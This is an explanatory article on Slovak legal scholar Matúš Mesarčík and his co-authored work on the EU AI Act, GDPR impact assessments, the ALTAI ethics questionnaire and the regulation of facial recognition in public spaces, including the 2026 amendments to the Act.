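# Matúš Mesarčík on the EU AI Act and ethics assessment of AI

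## Matúš Mesarčík, his institutions and the laws he studies

Matúš Mesarčík is a Slovak lawyer who specialises in the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), data protection and cybersecurity. He teaches at the Faculty of Law of Comenius University Bratislava and works as an ethics and law specialist at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT), a private research institute in the same city. Much of his writing on AI, most of it co-authored, concerns what EU law should require of people who build and use AI systems, and whether an organised ethical review can help them comply.

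Matúš Mesarčík's official staff record at Comenius University Bratislava, *Research/art/teacher profile of a person*, outlines his career. He completed his first law degree at Comenius in 2014, followed by a master's there and another in law and technology at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, and received his doctorate in administrative law in 2020. His early research was on data protection. His dissertation, he wrote in *Review of JUDr. Matúš Mesarčík, LL.M*, dealt with how new technologies change the notion of personal data. He spent the winter of 2019 to 2020 in Vienna comparing Austrian and Slovak rules on the liability of public authorities that mishandle such data. He became an associate professor in 2025 and spent about a month that summer at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, an AI research centre at the University of Cambridge.

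According to KInIT's *Matúš Mesarčík*, Mesarčík wrote the first Slovak university textbook on data protection, the first on AI regulation, and a monograph on public-law tools against online disinformation. He also advises public authorities and belonged to the expert group behind the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. ITAPA's *Matúš Mesarčík*, a speaker biography from a Slovak technology conference, lists him as deputy director of his university institute and Slovakia's only representative on the AI Advisory Forum, which advises on the EU's AI law.

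Mesarčík shares the views in his co-authored articles with his colleagues, and it is hard to say which ideas are his own. The university lists each author's share of a publication as a percentage. His share is half for a 2023 article defending the role of ethics in law, but only a fifth for an article on facial recognition that he wrote with four colleagues.

### The Kempelen Institute

KInIT (2024) gives its founding date as 9 September 2020. Its founders were former professors from the informatics faculty of the Slovak University of Technology. Innovatrics, the cybersecurity firm ESET, Tatra banka, the software company Softec and the communications agency Seesame paid for the launch, according to Innovatrics' *Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies, an International Private Research Lab*. The telecoms operator O2 has since joined them, according to KInIT's *Members & donors*.

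KInIT describes itself as an independent non-profit. It is more independent of the universities and the state academy than of business, since the chief executive of ESET chairs its board of trustees and executives of Tatra banka, Innovatrics and Softec also have seats. Innovatrics is a biometrics company, which is relevant to the institute's work on facial recognition, although a board seat is no evidence that the company influenced any argument.

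Matúš Mesarčík is a lawyer who leads on regulation and law at KInIT, a computer science institute. In KInIT's *Meet Juraj Podroužek*, the philosopher who founded and leads its ethics and regulation team says the institute's founders wanted people from the humanities and social sciences to work inside research and development teams, where they could turn abstract questions about ethics and regulation into everyday practice. Podroužek did not want them to be "philosophers sitting in the corner criticising everyone else". He and the institute's director, Mária Bieliková, did the ethics work at first, and Mesarčík joined later.

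An engineer knows what a system does with its data, a philosopher can help the team see whom it might hurt, and a lawyer can tell them which of those harms the law already covers. Podroužek says the hardest part of working together is still finding a common language. The team has used this mix of skills to assess companies' AI systems, and Mesarčík's articles on compliance also draw on it.

### The General Data Protection Regulation

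The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the EU's main law on personal data. Personal data, such as a name, a licence plate or an online identifier, is any information about a person who can be identified directly or by combining details. Most duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The controller must have a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, collect no more data than the purpose requires, and keep the data secure.

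The GDPR sets stricter rules for special categories of personal data, which include data on health, political opinions and religion. Biometric data fall into a special category when a controller uses them to identify a particular person. This includes a numerical template that software derives from a face in a holiday photograph for matching, but the photograph itself does not qualify merely because it shows a face. Controllers may process special categories of data only if an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

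Article 35 requires the controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The controller must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures against them. Large-scale monitoring of public places always requires a DPIA. If the risk stays high despite the measures, the controller must consult the data protection authority before starting.

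### How the AI Act works

The GDPR regulates how personal data is used. It deals much less with whether an AI system is accurate or whether anyone can overrule it. The European Commission proposed a separate law for AI in April 2021, and Mesarčík, Soľárová and colleagues (2021) responded to that draft with a stance paper for KInIT. The final AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, was published in July 2024. It applies alongside the GDPR, so a company whose AI system processes personal data has to follow both.

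The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and most systems fall into the lowest tier, where it imposes almost nothing. At the top are practices that it bans outright. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, counts nine:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage for facial recognition databases
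- emotion recognition in workplaces and education
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces
- generating non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material

Several of these bans have exceptions. Police may still use real-time identification for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, under conditions that include prior authorisation.

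High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an outside safety check under the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product. Software for robot-assisted surgery is one example. A system can also be high-risk because it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, exam scoring, credit scoring, policing and remote biometric identification. A provider can argue that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, but must document that judgement and register the system.

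When a company sells a program that ranks job applications, the company is the provider. It must manage risks throughout the program's life, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, keep logs, design the program so that a person can oversee it, and make it adequately accurate and secure. It then carries out a conformity assessment to check that the program meets these requirements. For most Annex III uses the provider does this itself; only biometric systems may need an outside body. The employer who uses the program is the deployer, and must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and inform the workers concerned. Some deployers, mainly public bodies and private firms that provide public services, must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first use.

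A third group of duties, in Article 50, concerns transparency. People must be able to tell when they are interacting with an AI system, providers of generative systems must mark their output in a form that software can detect, and deployers must disclose deepfakes.

The Council and the European Parliament added a chapter to the AI Act during the negotiations on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Providers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission and assess and mitigate systemic risks, as the Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

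National market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act for most AI systems, while the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces it for general-purpose models. Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office has also been solely responsible for supervising many systems that run on a model from the same company, and for supervising AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Fines for a banned practice can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

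### What applies in December 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates of several stages. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III would have begun to apply. The table combines its provisions with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

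| Date | What starts to apply | Effect of the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans; AI literacy duty | Literacy duty softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; rules on national authorities and penalties | Same date |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application | Four more months for older generative systems to mark their output |
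| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | New |
| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised test environment, available in each member state | Postponed by a year |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in Annex I products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |

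In December 2026, all nine bans apply, along with the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models. The requirements for high-risk systems, which are the largest part of the Act and the part closest to Mesarčík's work on assessment, do not apply yet, and neither does the duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights. The seller of the recruitment program has another year, and possibly longer, because the high-risk rules don't cover a system already on the market before the deadline until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

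Missing technical standards were a large part of the reason for the delay, and late national authorities were the other reason. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, an official technical specification that the EU has recognised, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

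Some of the amendments change substance as well as dates. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. The European Union also moved most AI in machinery out of the Act's direct scope and into the separate machinery regulation. Another change concerns special categories of data under the GDPR, such as ethnicity, which a developer may need to know to test whether a system treats ethnic groups differently. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data for this purpose, and the omnibus extends the permission to other providers and to deployers. They may do so only where strictly necessary and where synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and they must delete the data afterwards.

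Organisations that already carry out DPIAs also have less work to do, because a deployer may now refer to or copy the relevant parts of its DPIA when it assesses the impact on fundamental rights.

### The Ethics Guidelines and ALTAI

Before the EU had a law on AI it had a set of ethical guidelines, and KInIT's assessments owe a good deal to them. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, after a public consultation that drew more than 500 comments. As Digital Watch's *EU High-Level Expert Group presents ethics guidelines for AI* summarises them, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements:

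1. **Human agency and oversight.** People can make informed decisions about the system and can step in when it goes wrong.
2. **Technical robustness and safety.** The system works reliably, withstands attack and has a fallback if it fails.
3. **Privacy and data governance.** Personal data stay protected, and the data are of good quality.
4. **Transparency.** Developers can trace and explain how the system reaches its results, and users know that they are dealing with AI.
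5. **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** The team looks for unfair bias, makes the system accessible and consults the people it affects.
6. **Societal and environmental well-being.** The assessment extends to society, democracy and the natural environment.
7. **Accountability.** Someone answers for the outcomes, outsiders can audit the system, and people who suffer harm can obtain redress.

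The guidelines ended with a list of questions for developers and deployers. The expert group revised the list after a trial with organisations and published it separately in July 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). Its questions are grouped by requirement. Those on human agency, for instance, cover whether users might come to rely too heavily on the system and what the team has done to prevent that. Completing the list is voluntary, and no authority checks the answers.

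Much of the list later became binding law in the AI Act. The requirements for high-risk systems include an article each on human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency. For AI systems, the Act leaves environmental well-being and the involvement of affected people in design mostly to voluntary codes of conduct. A provider could therefore meet every high-risk requirement and still have no answer to several of ALTAI's questions.

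## 2021 to 2022: changes sought in the AI Act and the case against a general ban on facial recognition

After discussing the 2021 proposal for the AI Act with KInIT's experts and surveying them, Mesarčík, Soľárová and colleagues raised ten concerns about it in *Stance on the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament*. They welcomed a general law on AI but thought the proposal needed several revisions.

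The table compares their requests with the final Act, as published by the Council of the European Union, and with the 2026 amendments. Many other organisations lobbied on the same points, and there is no evidence that the paper caused any of the changes.

| Concern | What the authors asked for | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | New wording and criteria for intelligent behaviour | Partly met |
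| Banned practices | More evidence and clearer terms | Partly met |
| High-risk list | New areas and faster updating | Not met |
| Ethics | Recognition of ALTAI and a binding ethical risk assessment | Partly met |
| Systems already in use | Some duties, and a definition of "significant change" | Partly met |
| Transparency | A general duty, with details in later rules | Partly met |
| Deepfakes | High-risk status and coverage of text | Partly met |
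| Remote biometrics | Strict rules instead of a general ban | Met |
| Supervision | A stronger EU body | Partly met |
| Fines | As few exemptions for public authorities as possible | Not met |

### The definition of AI and the bans

The 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software that was "developed with" a technique on an attached list and could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The list ranged from machine learning to ordinary statistical methods. Mesarčík and colleagues thought this covered too much, and objected especially to the statistical methods. In their version, the software had to contain a listed technique and "directly or indirectly influence generated outputs". They also wanted experts to set criteria for intelligent behaviour, such as adaptability or learning, that a technique would have to meet.

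The new wording would probably have broadened the definition. A program can indirectly influence an output without generating one, so a simple average that feeds into a bank's lending decision might have counted as AI. Only the added criteria would have narrowed the definition. The final Act moved towards such criteria by dropping the list of techniques and requiring that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Adaptiveness is optional under the final definition.

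The authors agreed with most of the bans but found some of their terms vague. They feared that the ban on harmful subliminal techniques could cover an advertising algorithm whose targeting happened to discriminate. The final Act applies that ban only where the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under Recital 29, lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation. The Commission has since issued guidelines on the bans, as the authors wanted.

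### The high-risk list

Mesarčík and colleagues found three areas missing from the high-risk list in Annex III. The first was the environment, where their example was AI that uses large amounts of computing power for marginal gains in performance. The second was transport, which the proposal covered only as part of critical infrastructure. The third was the "attention economy", meaning businesses that make money by holding people's attention. They argued that a social network's AI should count as high-risk if the network lets disinformation spread and profits from the attention it attracts. They modelled this on biometrics, where a use that falls outside the ban can still be high-risk.

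Providers would probably struggle to apply the rule on disinformation. The Act mostly classifies systems by their intended purpose, and few platforms intend their feeds to spread falsehoods. The rule would either cover almost every recommendation algorithm funded by advertising or require someone to decide first what counts as disinformation. The final Annex III has no general entry for recommendation algorithms or for the environment, and road traffic still appears only under critical infrastructure.

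The authors also thought it would take too long to add new areas to the list. The Commission can add new uses by itself, but only within existing areas. A new area requires a full legislative procedure, which they said could take years. They warned that risky systems would escape the rules in the meantime, and that the Commission might be tempted to put new uses in areas where they did not belong. They preferred the approach of the eIDAS Regulation, the EU's law on electronic identification, under which the Commission set the technical specifications for different levels of assurance in a separate regulation.

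The comparison with eIDAS is loose. The legislature created the eIDAS levels and left the technical detail to the Commission, whereas adding a high-risk area would determine which industries bear the Act's heaviest duties. The EU treaties reserve such essential choices for the legislature, and Article 7 of the final Act keeps the original limit. Legislation can also be faster than the authors feared. The 2026 amendments passed in about eight months, though under pressure from an approaching deadline.

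### Ethics and systems already in use

The proposal mentioned ethics only in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law but are not binding. Mesarčík and colleagues wanted the recitals to recognise ALTAI, the voluntary questionnaire, and the conformity assessment to include a compulsory assessment of ethical risk. They did not say who would judge the result, or whether a system that met every legal requirement could fail on ethical grounds. These are serious gaps, because a conformity assessment decides whether a company may sell its product, while many of ALTAI's questions are open-ended.

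Recital 27 of the final Act summarises the seven principles of the 2019 ethics guidelines, but calls them non-binding and does not name ALTAI. The conformity assessment covers only the Act's requirements. The fundamental rights assessment comes closest to what the authors wanted, but only certain deployers must carry it out, and it covers rights rather than ethics in general.

The proposal already exempted high-risk systems that were in use and did not change significantly. The authors said this would create a "double-track effect", with strict duties for new systems and very few for old ones. They accepted that a company could hardly collect its training data again, but said it could still write technical documentation, monitor the system and report incidents.

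The final Act did not adopt these partial duties, but it clarified "significant change", which recital 177 equates with "substantial modification", a term defined in Article 3. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets a deadline for the EU's own large databases as well as the 2030 deadline for public authorities' systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then made the double track more pronounced by letting providers keep selling a high-risk system after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, if they lawfully put at least one identical unit on the market before it.

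### Deepfakes and transparency

The proposal required people who used deepfakes to disclose them, but placed no other requirements on most deepfakes. Mesarčík and colleagues doubted that disclosure would protect viewers. People tend to believe what they have seen before, even when fact-checkers have disputed it, and they favour information that is easy to process. Both tendencies make a realistic video of a familiar politician more believable, so a label may not undo the impression it makes. Mesarčík and colleagues also complained that the proposal did not distinguish between warnings shown before the content and those shown afterwards.

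They also argued that the Commission had classified risks inconsistently. It had classed AI in recruitment and education as high-risk because it might affect people's prospects and rights. Deepfakes had already been used for revenge porn and to harass women, yet the Commission gave no reason for treating them as low-risk.

The argument about consistency is the stronger of the two. High-risk status would mainly have required the makers of deepfake software to document and test it, which would not make deepfakes less convincing. The authors came closer to a remedy when they asked society to decide which uses of deepfakes are unacceptable. The EU has now done this for one use. Its ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate material took effect in December 2026. Other deepfakes only have to be disclosed, at the latest when people first encounter them.

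The authors also wanted the rules to cover AI-generated text, and the final Act does. Providers must mark AI output, including text. Deployers must disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The authors acknowledged that researchers could not yet explain many AI systems. They therefore suggested a general transparency duty in the Act, with binding details to follow as the technology improved. Deployers will have to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III helps to make decisions about them, but only from December 2027. Voluntary codes provide the details on labelling AI output, and the 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to impose common labelling rules if a code proved inadequate.

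### Supervision and fines

The authors warned that some member states would lack the money and staff to supervise AI, particularly the large algorithms of international platforms. The proposal offered only an advisory board at EU level, and the authors wanted a more active body that would guide national authorities and hear appeals in cases about large-scale systems. They pointed out that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, could already settle disputes between its members.

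The AI Office now supervises many of these systems directly, which in one respect is more than they asked for. However, it is not an appeal body. A national authority can ask it to act on a system under its supervision, and the Office then has four months to say whether it will.

The last request concerned a clause that let member states exempt their public authorities from fines. The GDPR has a similar clause, and 21 member states had used it to exclude or alter such fines. Mesarčík and colleagues thought the exemption made little sense for AI because public authorities should set an example and provide essential services, where a faulty system can do particular harm to people's rights. They also argued that taxpayers have a right to know when an authority breaks the law. That is a better argument for publishing violations than for fines, which taxpayers would end up paying. Article 99 of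 the final Act still lets each member state decide how far to fine its own authorities.

### Two kinds of public space

Several EU bodies and campaign groups wanted to ban remote biometric identification in public spaces altogether. The stance paper called a ban a missed opportunity, since the technology could improve security at airports and sports events, and compared remote identification to showing an identity card at the entrance to a building. The comparison leaves out that a camera can identify people who do nothing and may not know it is there.

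Mesarčík and four other KInIT researchers developed the argument in *Reconsidering the regulation of facial recognition in public spaces* (Solarova, Podroužek and colleagues, 2022). The article begins by distinguishing two ways software can use the template it derives from a face. It can compare the template with one stored template to verify that people are who they claim to be, or search a whole database to find out who they are. The article is mainly about searches carried out at a distance.

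The authors objected that the 2021 proposal treated all publicly accessible places alike. They distinguished between two kinds:

- **Open public spaces**, such as streets and squares, which anyone can enter without being selected.
- **Semi-open public spaces**, such as airports and stadiums, where someone may control entry and visitors can expect a check.

They then considered four cases. At airports, passengers already expect to prove their identity. The operator should explain the system, delete the data after take-off and let a person review mistakes. It should also offer an equally reliable alternative, because passengers may worry that refusing a scan will look suspicious. They acknowledged that a biased system could single out certain groups for searches, but offered no specific remedy for airports.

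In office buildings, the company knows most of the people who come in. It can provide a separate entrance for those who refuse facial recognition and erase the data of anyone it turns away. The authors did not discuss whether employees can freely refuse facial recognition when their employer prefers it.

At stadiums, the system would look for people blacklisted for earlier violence. Visitors would receive clear information and could use another entrance. Staff would check any match before refusing entry.

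Facial recognition on streets was the difficult case, because passers-by do not expect to be identified and a town square has no separate entrance for people who want to avoid the cameras. Cameras might also discourage people from joining protests. The authors considered sending notifications to people's phones, but doubted that anyone could inform passers-by fairly before the cameras recognised them.

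The article sums up the comparison in a table of four countermeasures. The authors rated advance notice, separate entrances and keeping facial recognition optional as "good" in airports, offices and stadiums but "poor" on streets. They rated limits on data storage as "good" everywhere. The authors based these ratings on their own judgement and gave no scoring method or test results. The table leaves out false matches and racial bias, although the article discusses both at length.

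Solarova and colleagues give only one figure on how well street surveillance works. In Cologne, cameras analysed thousands of people a day, and less than 0.1 percent of what they recorded had any value as evidence. They took this from a report by European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups that supports a ban. The figure raises doubts about whether recording so many people is proportionate, but it does not measure how accurately the software recognises faces.

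### The case for a ban

The most authoritative call for a ban came from the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. In their *Joint Opinion 5/2021*, issued in June 2021, they asked for a general ban on the automated recognition of faces, gait, voices and other human features in publicly accessible spaces, whatever the purpose. Their main objection was that such systems would be disproportionate, because they must process many people's data to find a few. They also argued that there was still no way to inform all these people properly, and that people would lose their reasonable expectation of anonymity in public, and with it some of their freedom to speak, meet and move.

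European Digital Rights calls such uses "biometric mass surveillance" and argues that they treat everyone as a potential suspect. It criticised the 2021 proposal for restricting only real-time use by the police and leaving out searches of old footage and most uses by companies and other public bodies.

Solarova and colleagues replied that a ban is reasonable only when a technology by its nature creates risks that no countermeasure can balance. They thought facial recognition did not meet that test because its risks depend on where and how people use it, and the GDPR already addresses many of them. They feared that a general ban would cut short the public debate about which uses are acceptable.

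Their reply is convincing mainly in cases that are not central to the dispute. An employee who looks into a camera at an office door takes an active part in the check, as does a traveller at a passport gate. Under recital 9 of the 2021 proposal, offices were not even public spaces.

Stadiums are a better test, and the reply is weaker there. A blacklisted fan would choose the entrance without cameras, unless staff there checked everyone's identity just as carefully. If they did, facial recognition would mainly save time, which is a modest reason to scan a whole crowd. The authors noticed that opting out would defeat the purpose of street cameras but did not apply the same reasoning to stadiums.

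The data protection authorities had also anticipated part of the argument by citing the scanning of passengers in airports and railway stations as an example of disproportionate scanning. People who expect to show a passport at one desk may not expect cameras to follow them through the building. It is also unclear how the paper's scheme would classify a railway station that anyone can enter without a ticket.

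The two sides disagree less about facial recognition on streets. Solarova and colleagues accepted most of the objections to it and suggested that their distinction could help to mark "red lines", but they did not propose a ban even for streets.

The authors declared in their conflict-of-interest statement that Innovatrics, the biometrics company that helped pay for KInIT's launch, is a partner of the institute. The stance paper had mentioned business partners only in general terms. The connection is a reason for caution about the article's ratings, because readers have to take them on trust, although a company that sells facial recognition gains little from an article that finds street surveillance so hard to justify.

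### What the final Act does

The final Act did not adopt the distinction between open and semi-open spaces. Article 3 defines a publicly accessible space as any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, whatever the conditions of entry. Recital 19, in the Council of the European Union's text, lists stadiums and airports alongside roads and parks, and includes places that require a ticket. The definition excludes border control and workplaces meant only for staff and service providers. Simple verification, such as unlocking a phone or entering a secure building, does not count as remote identification.

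The rules depend mostly on who uses the technology, for what purpose and how quickly it identifies people, rather than on the type of place. Police may use real-time identification in public only to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must first allow it, and a court or an independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency the police may start at once and apply within 24 hours. Ireland and Denmark are not bound by these restrictions because of their special arrangements on justice and policing.

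Facial recognition searches of old footage are legal but classed as high-risk. When police use them to look for a particular suspect, they will generally need approval within 48 hours, and any search must have some link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. These rules apply from December 2027.

The ban on police use does not cover a private company that wants to scan a stadium crowd for people on its own blacklist. The company's system would count as high-risk, but the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. For now, the main obstacle is the GDPR, under which national authorities have already prohibited some uses of remote biometric identification.

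## 2022 to 2024: ethics assessments and compliance with EU law

Before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Mesarčík was already studying how the rules on AI, data protection and cybersecurity overlap. In *The regulatory intersections between artificial intelligence, data protection and cyber security* (2021), Jozef Andraško, Mesarčík and Ondrej Hamuľák reviewed the EU's strategy documents on AI, concentrating on personal data and cybersecurity. They cited documents ranging from the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics to the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI. These set out plans and principles but were not binding on companies. Anyone challenging an automated decision had to rely on existing law, mainly Article 22 of the GDPR.

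### Article 22 and the duty to explain

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by a machine if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A typical example is a bank's software rejecting a loan application. There are exceptions, for instance when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Other articles require the controller to give meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

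In the 2021 stance paper, Mesarčík and colleagues complained that academics and courts were still arguing about the scope of Article 22 three years after the GDPR began to apply. Many controllers, they wrote, took the position that the article did not cover them, and so avoided its transparency requirements. They offered no figures for this, but a company could easily do it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends and then claiming that a human decided.

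A December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA has since made the argument harder to defend. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a score falls under Article 22 if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The agency can no longer avoid the article just because its client makes the final decision.

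A second ruling, which the Court summarised in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), concerned what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the controller must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. For example, it could tell her how far the result would have changed with different data. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must show it to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

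To give such an explanation, a company has to know which data go into its system and how the system processes them. The assessment method that Mesarčík and his colleagues at KInIT were developing at the time included tracing this.

### Three additions to ALTAI

*Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Gavorník, Podroužek et al., 2022), a short workshop paper with Mesarčík as one of six authors, described the method. They had used ALTAI, the EU's voluntary questionnaire, with companies and research teams, and wanted to keep it as the core of an ethics-based assessment. But they thought its hundred or more questions led to very general advice. A team told to "Establish mechanisms to ensure fairness in your AI system" still does not know what to build. They therefore added a map of the people affected, a map of the data and a table of risks.

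The map of people separates direct stakeholders, who design, use or manage the system, from indirect ones, who feel its effects without dealing with it. The team places each group on a grid. One axis shows how much the system could foreseeably benefit or harm the group, and the other shows how aware of these effects, or sensitive to them, the group is. The team then plans how to communicate with the groups in each quarter. The grid is most useful for finding people who are strongly affected by the system but know little about it. Putting awareness and sensitivity on the same axis is awkward, though, because a child whose comments pass through a moderation tool may be very sensitive to its mistakes and completely unaware of them.

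The data map shows where the data come from, how they move through the system and who receives them. The authors used a mapping tool from the Open Data Institute, which also lets a team note whether each source is reliable, appropriate and fair to use. ALTAI has questions about privacy, but the authors had often seen them fail to uncover specific problems. The answers can also change over time. People may have accepted the collection of public data from the internet a few years ago but object to it now.

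For the last addition, the risk matrix, the team uses ALTAI's questions to start a discussion and writes down the risks that come up. It records who would suffer most from each risk, scores its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and decides what kind of action it can take. The authors printed three rows from the assessment of a facial recognition system:

| Risk | Most affected | Likelihood | Impact | Action | Countermeasure |
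|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forced recognition:** people cannot avoid identification | People the cameras capture, informed or not | 5 | 4 | Influence | Best-practice guidelines for the firms that install the system, such as separate entrances |
| **Lack of awareness:** people do not know what the system is for | People the cameras capture; society | 4 | 4 | Act | Information before people enter the area and before they opt in |
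| **Over-reliance:** people trust the machine instead of their own judgement | Operators; firms that install the system | 4 | 3 | Influence | Training on difficult cases; guidelines on accuracy in specific uses |

The authors do not explain how to combine the two scores. If a team multiplies them, as risk managers often do, forced recognition ranks first at 20, followed by lack of awareness at 16 and over-reliance at 12.

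They do not define the action labels either, but "influence" probably marks risks that the supplier cannot remove by itself. The supplier sells the software but does not decide whether an airport or stadium gets a second entrance. The most serious risk in the table, which the supplier itself scored at 20, therefore has a rather weak countermeasure, because the firms that install the system can ignore the guidelines. The supplier could make a second entrance a condition of sale.

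The scores come from discussion, and the authors did not test whether another team would reach the same ones. The printed rows also have no second score for the risk that remains after the countermeasure. A DPIA needs some judgement of that remaining risk to determine whether the controller must consult the authority.

### One assessment for two laws

Gavorník and colleagues argued that a company could reuse this work for the DPIA under the GDPR and for the conformity assessment in the proposed AI Act. They matched their additions to the two procedures roughly as follows:

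| Step | Use in a DPIA | Use in a conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder map | Collecting the views of the people whose data the system processes | Planning how to gather information from users after the system goes on sale |
| Data map | Describing the processing, including data sources and sharing | Examining data quality, design choices and possible bias |
| Risk matrix | Assessing risks to people's rights and choosing measures against them | Checking human oversight, robustness, cybersecurity and measures against bias |

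The data map matches the legal requirements most closely, because the GDPR expressly requires a systematic description of the processing. The stakeholder map goes further than either law requires. The authors acknowledged that the monitoring rule in the proposal mainly concerned business users, whereas their map includes people who never use the system.

The match is incomplete because a DPIA must also assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and the authors did not assign this question to any of their three tools. A team could score every risk and agree on every countermeasure without asking whether the stadium needs facial recognition. The EU's data protection authorities had called for a ban partly on grounds of proportionality.

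The authors also overstated how much the two procedures have in common. They listed an assessment of the risks to data subjects as one of four steps in a provider's internal conformity check. Annex VI of the Act sets out that check and contains only the other three steps, which cover quality management, technical documentation, and the development process with later monitoring. The check covers risks to fundamental rights only indirectly, through the separate duty to run a risk management system.

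The two duties also often fall on different organisations. The company that supplies a facial recognition system carries out the conformity assessment, while the stadium that decides to use it is the controller and must do the DPIA. A workshop with the supplier can produce useful material for the stadium, but it cannot establish where the stadium will put its cameras or how long it will keep the data. The claim about conformity assessments cannot be tested in practice until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

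### The dispute over "ethification"

Mesarčík, Podroužek and Gavorník (2023), in *On defense of “ethification” of law*, used the same method to make a more general argument. They used "ethification" to mean the spread of moral principles and values into legal discourse, including the rules that industry must follow. They argued that organisations often leave ethics out when using new technologies, although it could benefit both them and society. They also held that ethics-based assessments are already in line with the GDPR and the proposed AI Act. They chose facial recognition as their test case because it would require both a DPIA and a conformity assessment. They applied the stakeholder analysis, the data map and the list of risks and countermeasures to this case to show what ethics can reveal beyond the legal requirements.

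Van Dijk and Casiraghi (2020) had used the word more critically in *The “Ethification” of Privacy and Data Protection Law in the European Union*. They observed that ethics experts claim to go beyond the law but fall back on legal texts when they have to explain what ethics requires. Their main example was a 2018 guidance note for EU-funded research projects. It warned researchers that legal research is not necessarily ethical, yet it identified serious ethical risks largely by the GDPR's criteria for high-risk processing. It also recommended a DPIA to address ethical issues.

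Van Dijk and Casiraghi thought this could do real damage, because a philosopher who reviews a project's ethics may not have the training to judge a DPIA, and a "watered down" ethics screening could then replace a proper legal one. They accepted that plain-language guidance can help researchers who are not lawyers to obey the law, but said that whoever writes it should present it as help with legal compliance.

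They also doubted the common argument that ethics can keep up with technology while the law lags behind, because technology can also unsettle moral ideas, such as what people mean by friendship or autonomy. A company or expert group that writes ethical principles has no democratic mandate, and when somebody breaks those principles, people cannot rely on the safeguards of legislation and the courts. The later journal version, *The ‘Ethification’ of ICT Governance*, describes ethics as a "normative glue" that holds together groups with different interests.

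The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero had related doubts about early ethics-based approaches to AI. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) lists the four shortcomings he identified: uncertainty, heterogeneity, dependence on context, and the risk of "transplanting" ethical values into settings where they may not fit.

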